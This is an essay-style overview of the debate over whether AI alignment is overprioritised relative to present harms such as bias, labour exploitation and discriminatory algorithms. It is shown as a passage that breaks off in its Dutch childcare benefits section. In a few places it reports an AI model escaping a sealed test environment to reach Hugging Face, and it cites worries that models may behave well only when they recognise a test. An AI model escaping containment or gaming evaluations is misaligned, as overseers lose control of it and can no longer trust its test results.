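# Techno-solutionism and the charge that AI alignment is overprioritised relative to social problems

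## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Many of the people who do this work, and many of its donors, consider it one of the most pressing problems of the century. They expect AI systems to become far more capable than any person and fear what such systems would do with the wrong goals. Their critics, who include sociologists, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists, think alignment receives priority that should go to poverty, injustice, climate change and the damage AI already does. Many of these critics trace the mistake to techno-solutionism, the habit of treating a social or political problem as a technical one without first asking whether it is.

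The complaint combines several claims, and a fair amount of the bad temper in the debate comes from people replying to a different claim from the one that was made.

### Techno-solutionism

In the 1960s the physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the phrase "technological fix" for solving a social problem through engineering, with little change in how people behave. "Solutionism" is a pejorative term for a similar idea. The writer Evgeny Morozov borrowed it from architecture and urban planning and used it to criticise Silicon Valley in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). Morozov allows that the proposed solutions may well work. He objects that someone first recasts a messy situation as a neatly defined problem with a computable answer, and then solves something other than what people cared about.

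Online education is one of Morozov's examples. Start-ups at the time offered courses to hundreds of thousands of students, who graded one another's work and never met an instructor. These courses spread information cheaply, but they don't provide an education if that means learning to think critically. Because administrators watch costs, cheap courses can also draw support away from slower and more ambitious reforms.

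Morozov also makes the stronger claim that many supposed problems are not problems at all, and that inefficiency and ambiguity in politics are often virtues. This claim applies poorly to alignment, since hardly anyone would consider it good for an AI system to escape human control. The worry about who defined the problem and what they left out still applies.

Six years later, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) gave computer scientists a version of the idea that they could apply to their own work. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* describes five traps that computer scientists fall into when they try to build fair algorithms. The last is the "solutionism trap", the failure to see that "the best solution to a problem may not involve technology". The paper's running example is the risk score that some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.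 The score predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing. An engineer can make it more accurate, then correct it for racial disparities, then model how judges respond to it. Each step takes in more of the social setting, but an engineer who starts from the tool and works outwards never considers whether to build it. Defendants may miss hearings largely because they are poor, for instance, and paying their bus fare might then do more good than improving the score.

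Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, applied the idea of the solutionism trap to research on advanced AI. Pi's main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at nearly every mental task. Pi argues that researchers trying to make AGI safe assume it will be built, and so don't ask whether anyone should build it.

Technical work can address social problems without being solutionist. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) rejects the idea that technology can "solve" injustice on its own, but describes ways computing can support other efforts. A critic who calls alignment research solutionist therefore has to show that researchers skipped a question, not just that they write code.

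### The two communities and their ideas

Alignment researchers worry that an AI system will pursue its task by means its makers did not want, and they see a 2026 case as an example. OpenAI was testing a model in what should have been a sealed environment, and the model found a way out and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, disputes the usual account of this incident, but not that it happened.

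AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI, including alignment failures. A typical project would test, before a company releases a model, whether the model tries to break out of its environment. AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with bias, labour, privacy, accountability and other social effects. A typical project would check whether a court's risk score makes more errors about Black defendants than about white ones. Such a disparity would be a present harm, the term used here for damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers and pollution.

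The names "safety" and "ethics" for the two sides are both disputed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety issue for the people it harms. "Ethics" is also a poor name for one side, because the other draws heavily on moral philosophy. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the idea of two hostile camps is a caricature, but they find a real underlying disagreement. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build AI agents beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers think the chance of that in the foreseeable future is negligible or nil.

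The safety side also uses the terms "superintelligence" and "existential risk". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. A system that could outdo the best chemists, generals and lawyers would qualify, but a chess program would not. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include an engineered virus that killed everyone and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would not count if humanity recovered.

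Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose which problems to work on and fund. Its best-known early advice was to give to charities that hand out mosquito nets, because a net costs a few dollars and malaria kills children. Effective altruists are divided over longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong version, the main one. A longtermist deciding between nets and research on preventing extinction counts both the children the nets would save and everyone who would never be born if humanity died out.

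### Four claims in one complaint

"Alignment is overprioritised" can mean any of the following.

- Alignment research mistakes political questions for engineering ones. This is the framing argument.
- Talk of extinction draws attention, money or law away from present harms. This is the distraction argument.
- Alignment ranks first only because of a faulty way of weighing tiny probabilities and future people. This is the weighting argument.
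- It is wrong to put alignment first on the ground that an aligned superintelligence could then solve the other problems. That ground is the deferral argument. It belongs to the defenders of alignment, and the critics' claim is that it fails.

These claims do not depend on one another. On the Hugging Face episode, Ball relays the view of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that OpenAI lacked proper security, since its engineers had turned safeguards off and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. If Mitchell is right, headlines about an AI "gone rogue" shift the blame from a company to a machine. This argument about framing would hold even if the headlines had not displaced any stories about fraud or deepfakes, and it does not depend on the odds of extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies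 hold such power over the future, "whether or not" AI ends the species.

The distraction argument can likewise hold where the framing argument fails. Deflecting an asteroid is an almost purely technical problem, but a government that thought about nothing else could still neglect the lead in its water pipes. The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, which researchers have begun to test by experiment, and it requires that attention or money come out of a shared pool. Bristow and colleagues list several points on which the two sides disagree, including how far resources are zero-sum.

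To illustrate the weighting argument, suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If we also count a hundred trillion people who might live later, the same reduction saves about a hundred million lives on average, more than almost any health programme could save. Critics think at least one step in this calculation is wrong, but they disagree about which.

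Even if this objection is sound, it does not apply to everyone who puts alignment first. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million deaths on average, and this figure does not depend on a tiny probability or on counting people not yet born. How much of that danger the next grant could remove is a separate question, and the amount might be tiny. A critic of Hubinger has to challenge the 10 percent itself, as Ball does when he calls it a number "plucked out of thin air". That dispute is about evidence, and it needs a different answer from a dispute about how to weigh evidence, though the two are easy to confuse.

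As for deferral, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Someone who believed this might see mosquito nets as a stopgap and good AI as the cure. One objection is that many people die of diseases that medicine can already treat cheaply, so a lack of medical knowledge isn't what kills them. Even if this objection is entirely right, someone who expects superintelligence to cure nothing still has a reason to stop it from killing everyone.

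Even if critics proved the framing argument, that alone would not show that alignment is overprioritised. It might show instead that controlling advanced AI is one of the most important political problems, with too many engineers working on it and too few lawyers, trade unionists and legislators.

### Too much of what?

"Overprioritised" can mean that alignment takes too large a share of the available money or effort, or that the next dollar or hour would do more good elsewhere. Economists call the good done by the next dollar its marginal value, which can differ greatly from the importance of the problem. Smallpox was among the worst diseases in history, but another dollar for treating smallpox patients would now achieve nothing, because there are none. A rare disease with a cheap, untried remedy might be the best use of the next thousand dollars, though it would not warrant a large share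 of the health budget.

Effective altruists mostly argue about where the next dollar should go, so they give weight to neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Where little work has been done, the easy gains are probably still available. Critics are more often concerned with the share of resources that alignment receives, which depends on the total used. In the same year, alignment could take up half of one foundation's grants, a tenth of newspaper coverage of AI and a tiny fraction of government spending. A critic who complains about the foundation and a defender who points to governments can both be right without answering each other.

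The two meanings of "overprioritised" coincide when a single donor controls the whole budget and each extra dollar in a field does a little less good than the one before. Giving a field too much is then the same as pushing its marginal value below that of the alternatives. Nobody controls the world's budget, so outside that case a speaker needs to say which meaning they intend.

### A short history

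The main objections predate today's chatbots. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That same year, after attending an effective altruism conference at Google, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that the movement was drifting from global poverty towards AI on the basis of tiny probabilities and astronomical numbers of future people. His article set out nearly all of the weighting argument. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times that fear of superintelligence was distracting people from the discrimination that machine learning was already causing.

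These disputes stayed mostly among specialists until 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Bristow and colleagues recount that researchers on the social risks of AI objected sharply that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over harms the industry was already causing. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. In June, the journal Nature published an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI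 poses risks today*. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes 2023 as the year the split became impossible to ignore. Arguments on social media and at conferences turned personal while governments sought advice from both groups.

The dispute intensified again in the autumn of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 7 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Researchers had left with such warnings before, but this time, Nolan reported, current employees agreed. Hubinger gave the 10 percent figure and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

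The replies came within days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against smears and accepted that AI carries many real risks, but argued that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. On 14 September Ball listed fraud, child sexual abuse images, breach of copyright and political deepfakes as the dangers that needed urgent laws, and cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that existential claims can become a smokescreen for them, intended or not. Ball did not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of bad faith. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) criticised the executives more harshly, saying that they grow rich while the public argues about apocalypse and overlooks data centres and AI weapons. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the safety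 movement, also emphasised present harms in interviews that year.

Writers with similar politics disagreed. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published on the same day as Lennard's article and also from the American left, Futrelle (2026) drew the opposite lesson from the recent reports, that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. By November the argument had moved on to the press. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) complained that journalists kept giving a platform to people from longtermist circles, and counted Coxon among them, while knowing little about where their ideas came from. Torres had spent ten years inside the movement and several more as one of its fiercest critics.

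## The case that present harms should come first

Gebru and Torres, along with the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, belong to a loose group of critics who want governments, funders and researchers to deal with present harms before they worry about an AI that might one day escape control. The critics differ in emphasis, but their shared case rests on four premises.

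1. AI systems already harm people, and researchers have documented the harm.
2. The harm falls mostly on people with little power to avoid it or to complain.
3. Identifiable companies and agencies build, sell and use these systems, and they are responsible for the results.
4. Existing law can reach those companies and agencies.

### Documented harm and the law

Present harms from AI are well documented. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three misclassified lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time, while the worst misclassified darker-skinned women about 35 percent of the time. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of sickness. Because the health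 system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm ranked the Black patients as healthier than they were. Silva (2026) cites both studies in *Whose Safety?*, along with a 2024 finding of covert prejudice in language models against speakers of African American English.

Other harms come from making the systems. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recalls a 2023 report in Time that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. One such worker said that five months of the job had cost him his family, as Gebru recounted at a 2023 event, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

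Bender, Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, and Gebru lost her job at Google in the dispute over it. She told The Markup that a parrot that speaks in coherent sentences is impressive but is only repeating things, and that calling a model intelligent lets its maker give up responsibility for building something safe. The parrot comparison no longer fits well, since models now routinely produce work that nobody had written before. Her point about responsibility doesn't depend on the comparison, because a company is responsible for a defective product however intelligent the product is.

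Gebru made the legal argument most directly in the autumn of 2026, just after President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws".

US agencies have acted against some of AI's present harms under laws that were not written for AI. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal age discrimination case over hiring software that had automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its cameras had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

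But both cases involved a fairly crude wrong and an agency willing to pursue it. People turned down by a hiring program seldom learn why, and a worker in Nairobi hired by a contractor will struggle to sue a company in San Francisco. The hospital algorithm discriminated without anyone intending it to, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Existing law can reach many of these harms on paper, but how many it reaches in practice depends on who enforces it, which is a reason to spend more effort on enforcement.

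### From "serious" to "first"

Even if all four premises are true, present harms might still belong second. The premises establish that these harms are real, unfair and fixable, but not how they compare with other risks. If Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction were right, Rite Aid's cameras would be just as unjust but much less urgent to address.

One way critics fill the gap is to give harms that have happened priority over predicted ones. This is a sensible guard against hype, but it can't be an absolute rule, because human extinction would leave nobody to document it. Full-scale nuclear war hasn't happened either, and few people think governments should wait for one before acting on the risk.

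Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, appeals to fairness instead. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that these groups don't matter until then. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores present harms, but it doesn't settle which harms should come first, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people in these groups.

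Some defenders of the opposite ranking have argued just as loosely. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she had asked Elon Musk whether climate change was the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every single human and that AI could. Silva quotes a similar remark from Max Tegmark, the co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true of any extinction risk, however unlikely, so it can't show that this one deserves priority. Priority also depends on how probable the extinction is and on the chance of changing that probability.

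Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, called the prospect of AI replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Gebru replies that the prospect isn't credible. She thinks the companies are selling faulty, unreliable systems as all-powerful ones. The two sides therefore disagree about what the machines can do, and evidence about facial recognition won't settle that disagreement.

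### Systems with no defined task

Gebru and Torres also argue against building general AI at all, and their argument does not depend on whether it could ever take over.

Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do. The makers of a program that translates Amharic medical leaflets into English know its inputs, its users and what failure looks like, so they can decide how many errors are tolerable and then count them. General AI has no specific job to test against. Globaia collects four definitions of AGI from people in the field, each describing a different kind of system. OpenAI's covers systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while another requires a single algorithm that can learn and act in any environment. Gebru and Torres argue that no set of tests can cover the use of a system that is supposed to do anything for anyone, so nobody can certify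 it as safe in the way that engineers certify other products.

Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta took the public demo down after three days. Gebru and Torres also argue that builders of general models need so much data that they stop checking it. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train popular image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

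They conclude that builders should make bounded tools. Gebru praised one company that does, Te Hiku Media, in an interview with Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026). The New Zealand company builds software on a small budget to help revive a language. General models can hurt such firms even where the models perform worse. The technology chief of Lesan, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models did poorly in those languages.

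Current models are far more reliable than Galactica, which is four years old, but that doesn't answer the argument. A better reply is that buyers can test a general model at each job they give it. A hospital that wants summaries of patient notes can check the summaries, just as it would check the work of a new employee who could also do many other jobs. Evaluators can also test for what a system must never do, such as help someone make a nerve agent, without deciding what it is for. These tests are useful, but they reveal little about jobs and dangers that nobody thought to test.

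The more awkward problem for Gebru and Torres is that their own side's best evidence comes from bounded tools, such as the programs that misread Black women's faces and the hospital algorithm. The hospital algorithm performed its one task as designed, but the task was wrong. A defined task makes it possible to show that a system is unfair, which probably explains why researchers caught these cases, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks before the system goes on sale.

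Some safety researchers agree that certain systems can't be tested, but for a different reason. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing in Science, urge governments to prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". They worry that a capable enough system could behave well because it recognises a test, or do damage during one. OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face during a test. Gebru's concern is instead that some systems are too poorly specified to check, but both concerns are reasons against building a system first and looking for the dangers afterwards.

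### The TESCREAL thesis

In a history published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Gebru and Torres set out to explain why companies want general AI if it is so hard to test and so costly. They gave the name TESCREAL to a cluster of seven movements.

The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to remake the human body and mind, and the extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sudden break in history, while cosmists hope our successors will spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalists, who gathered around the blog LessWrong, try to overcome biased thinking, and many decided AI was the most important thing to think about. At the Truthdig event, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the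 bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top.

The line of descent begins with the English scientist Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. American states took it up, and California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, used the word "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to improve people without controlling whom they married, which Gebru and Torres call the second wave of eugenics. Modern transhumanists organised in the late 1980s. One of their heirs, Ben Goertzel, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted AI that would go beyond humans.

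According to Globaia's account of the paper, the investor Peter Thiel then gave more than $1.6 million to the institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist who did most to spread the fear of superintelligence. Thiel, Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

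Gebru and Torres do not merely say that these people knew each other. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, states their conclusion: the racism, classism and ableism of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. They also hold that those who promise utopia and those who predict doom share one vision of the future and differ mainly on the odds. In Gebru's reading, both groups are telling the public that only the right people can be trusted with the machine. (Whether companies profit from talk of doom is a separate matter.)

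The most detailed reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by the writer Ozy Brennan, who grants that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will shape the future. A medieval peasant would likewise find Republicans and Democrats very similar, since both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan argues that people can share these assumptions without sharing an ideology. Plenty of effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the stars, and Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all.

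Brennan also denies that people worry about AI because they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous futures. Brennan argues that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance, and that people worry because they think the danger is large and close. But Gebru told the Truthdig audience that, more than ten years earlier, someone back from an effective altruism conference had given her the tiny-chance argument. Both can be right, because the arguments that draw people to a cause often differ from the ones that keep them in it.

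Brennan gives two inconsistent accounts of the disagreement. The first is that it is factual: someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, someone who doesn't will worry about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". By the end, Brennan says the disagreement is entirely about what utopia should look like. The factual account is more useful, but it is overstated, because philosophy matters a great deal if the odds are one in a million, even though it hardly matters at Hubinger's odds.

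### Whether ancestry matters

Even if the family tree is accurate in every detail, it wouldn't show that AI is safe, or that a superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Regression is no less useful as a statistical technique because Galton worked it out while studying heredity, and researchers now use it to expose racial bias in algorithms.

The scholar Anita Say Chan presented *Predatory Data* (2025) at a discussion with Gebru and Torres hosted by Data & Society. The book traces today's "big data" back to eugenicists' techniques for measuring and predicting people. That too may be good history, and a reason to examine closely what a company measures and why, but it doesn't replace that examination.

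The origin of a belief does affect how far to trust the people who hold it. If a community believes superintelligence is coming because the belief makes its members feel important, the number of believers is poor evidence, and outsiders should give less weight to their probability estimates. This is less true of converts from outside the community, and it doesn't apply to experiments that anyone can repeat. Gebru said in 2023 that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern machine learning, had not belonged to the bundle, and she attributed their change of mind to the influence of people who did. She may be right about that, but to show that they are wrong, she would still have to say what is wrong with their reasons.

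The history could also explain present attitudes, and Gebru and Torres do have evidence for this. Torres found messages from the extropians' 1996 mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an ordinary IQ. These are ugly facts about particular people and organisations, but the argument that such attitudes led to harmful products is weaker. Nobody has shown that transhumanists influenced the hospital algorithm, and the health system's long history of spending less on Black patients is enough to explain the harm.

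### Whose harms safety research studies

In November 2026, Silva tried to test a claim about whom AI safety research leaves out, which is easier to test than a claim about the field's ancestors. The study covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. It starts from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he were humanity. If Wynter is right, research on AI safety should refer to protecting humanity but rarely mention Black people. Silva stated in advance which results would count against this prediction.

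A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they narrowly overtook ethics papers.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
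|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing. Silva found 254 papers that focused on race, and just three described the racial harm as a safety problem. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 percent of the papers in the study.

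The labels are fairly reliable. Those from a different company's model matched the original labels almost perfectly on which papers named Black communities, and less well on which papers belonged in the study. When the labels differed, one author decided, and kept the original label 73 percent of the time. Abstracts are a limited source, however, since a paper may discuss race only in its later pages.

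The definitions are a bigger problem. Under the instructions, research on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. A paper about racial bias would therefore usually have been classed as ethics, so the table's count of zero safety papers mentioning race is partly a result of the sorting. Silva acknowledges the rule but says the count doesn't depend on the label. The finding about vocabulary holds up better, because the model coded the words in each abstract separately from its label. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training itself, harmed speakers of African American English. They presented these as ethics findings, although the filters were meant to make models safer.

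So the study gives good evidence of a division of labour and of a blind spot within it, but it can't show that the division is a mistake. Most of the safety papers are about studying the insides of models, attacking them or training them to behave, and 37 percent describe no harm to anyone. A paper on how a network stores facts doesn't name Black communities because it doesn't name any group of people. Wynter would reply that leaving people unnamed leads readers and writers to assume the default human. That is more persuasive for the safety policies AI companies publish than for papers on neural networks, because the policies determine which dangers oblige a company to act. Silva notes that most of them don't oblige the company to act on racial discrimination, however widespread. The policies of the chip-maker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions.

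Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, about 1.3 percent, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, detecting deception, measuring dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Silva left out preprints and company reports, where much of that work appears, so the true share is surely higher. Even so, the finding fits neither side's account of the field, since safety research at the main conferences rarely studied the catastrophes that critics say it is obsessed with.

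## The case that alignment is a technical answer to political questions

Silva's figures show which harms safety researchers study. The framing argument concerns how those researchers pose the problem, so it would still apply if they studied every harm from bias to extinction.

Alignment researchers ask how to make an AI system do what people want. Someone must first decide whether the system should exist, whose wants it should serve and who may overrule it. Those decisions are political because they divide power and risk among people who disagree, and a few companies currently make most of them. On this argument, researchers who take the decisions as given and work on the remaining engineering make the hard part look technical, whatever their motives.

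Pi's commentary lists three symptoms of this mistake: researchers treat general AI as inevitable, neglect power and leave decisions to experts.

### Whether to build it

Pi says that the inevitability of AGI is an unproven story that can fulfil itself, because people don't try to prevent what they expect to happen anyway. Müller and Spielkamp describe how this happens in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say people start by assuming that AGI has some probability of arriving, but forget the probability as the argument goes on. People then treat AGI as a fixed constraint on every other policy, rather than as an outcome that policy can encourage or prevent.

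Pi also points out that experts disagree about whether AGI is feasible. AI's rapid progress since April 2025 has weakened that point, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because societies sometimes choose not to do things they could do. Pi's examples are nuclear weapons and human embryo research, where governments and scientists limited the research itself as well as its uses. In 1990, for instance, Britain barred scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

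Neither the 14-day limit on embryo research nor the nuclear treaties are very encouraging examples for AI. The embryo limit was easy to follow because for decades nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive that long, and little money depended on it. Nuclear treaties are a closer comparison, and they slowed the spread of the weapons without stopping it.

Many alignment researchers would reply that they consider AGI likely, not inevitable, and that preparing for it doesn't mean wanting it. But alignment research may well have sped up AI development. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI then used the method to turn an erratic text generator into ChatGPT. The same training taught models to refuse many harmful requests, so calling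 the work a mistake would be unfair. Still, its role in creating ChatGPT is good evidence for Pi's view that research on building AI safely also affects whether companies build it.

### Power and experts

Companies trying to build AGI also pay for safety research and hire independent safety researchers. Pi thinks this affects which questions researchers feel able to ask: they can get money to study how to deploy AGI safely, but not whether anyone should develop it.

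Pi's main example of a conflict of interest is less convincing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, helped draft a California AI safety bill while, in Pi's words, "running a for-profit evaluation company". The conflict was real, and Hendrycks announced in 2024 that he would give up his stake. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed, so the episode is weak evidence that safety advocates serve the big companies' interests.

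Alignment researchers seem to have neglected the question of power, but they have not ignored it altogether. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, cites the alignment researcher Nate Soares's warning that a sufficiently powerful system would give a small group enormous influence over humanity's future. The review also notes that researchers seldom mention this risk and concentrate on technical problems.

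Pi's complaint about experts is about who can take part in AI meetings. Britain held its 2023 AI Safety Summit largely behind closed doors, and the AI Safety Institute made a later meeting in San Francisco invitation-only. Civil society groups had a separate event called the AI Fringe. France consulted more widely before its 2025 summit, collecting more than 10,000 contributions from citizens and 200 from experts, though Pi notes that these mostly reflected European and American views.

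However, consultation doesn't give the people consulted the power to decide. In 2023 an article in The Conversation argued that public debate and democratic institutions should set the rules for AI, and that technologists "shouldn't be the ones deciding what risks and which values count". It warned that a company could gather feedback from many more people without letting them raise the bigger questions.

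### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish "direct alignment", in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others, from "social alignment", in which it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ when there are externalities, costs or benefits that fall on people who never agreed to them.

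In one of their examples, an engineer called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, but it also makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about. If he knows about the polarisation and carries on, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed. The software and the damage are the same in both cases. Better engineering could help Mark in the first case, but in the second he won't change the system unless someone makes him.

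Alignment researchers often leave it unclear which sense of alignment they mean. Korinek and Balwit quote a 2020 definition by Hubinger in which an aligned AI avoids actions that "we" would judge bad or dangerous, and point out that "we" could mean the operators or all of humanity.

Social alignment has its own difficulty, because a society may not have consistent goals. Suppose three voters rank three policies. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority preference gives an AI no consistent ranking to follow. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that any method of combining individual rankings that meets a few modest conditions will sometimes fail to produce a consistent overall ranking, unless one person dictates all the choices.

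Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it never goes against a preference that society generally shares. This standard offers no guidance where people really disagree. They think there is broad agreement, for example, on opposing discrimination against minorities and supporting basic measures to avoid human extinction.

Nearly everyone thinks extinction is bad, so a programme to prevent it looks neutral. Müller and Spielkamp distrust this kind of agreement. They argue that putting extinction first lets powerful people avoid disputes about rights and justice, which are harder to quantify, and they also object to the false precision of calculations about extinction. This is a fair warning, though wide agreement is usually a reason for a government to act. They could better argue that agreeing on the danger doesn't settle who bears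 the burden of preventing it. A pause in AI development might delay a medicine, and a ban on secret training might require intrusive inspections.

Widely shared values can also be unjust. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses one response, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI agents to obey the law. Laws come from a public political process, whereas the values that developers choose may have no democratic backing. But laws can be unjust too, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which harmed thousands of families.

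### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96 percent for low-income households. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so a family may have to return some of the money.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the program that the authority adopted in 2013 to choose which applications to check. Its developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The program scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent high-scoring ones to an official, who had no information about why the score was high, and suspended the family's payments in the meantime.

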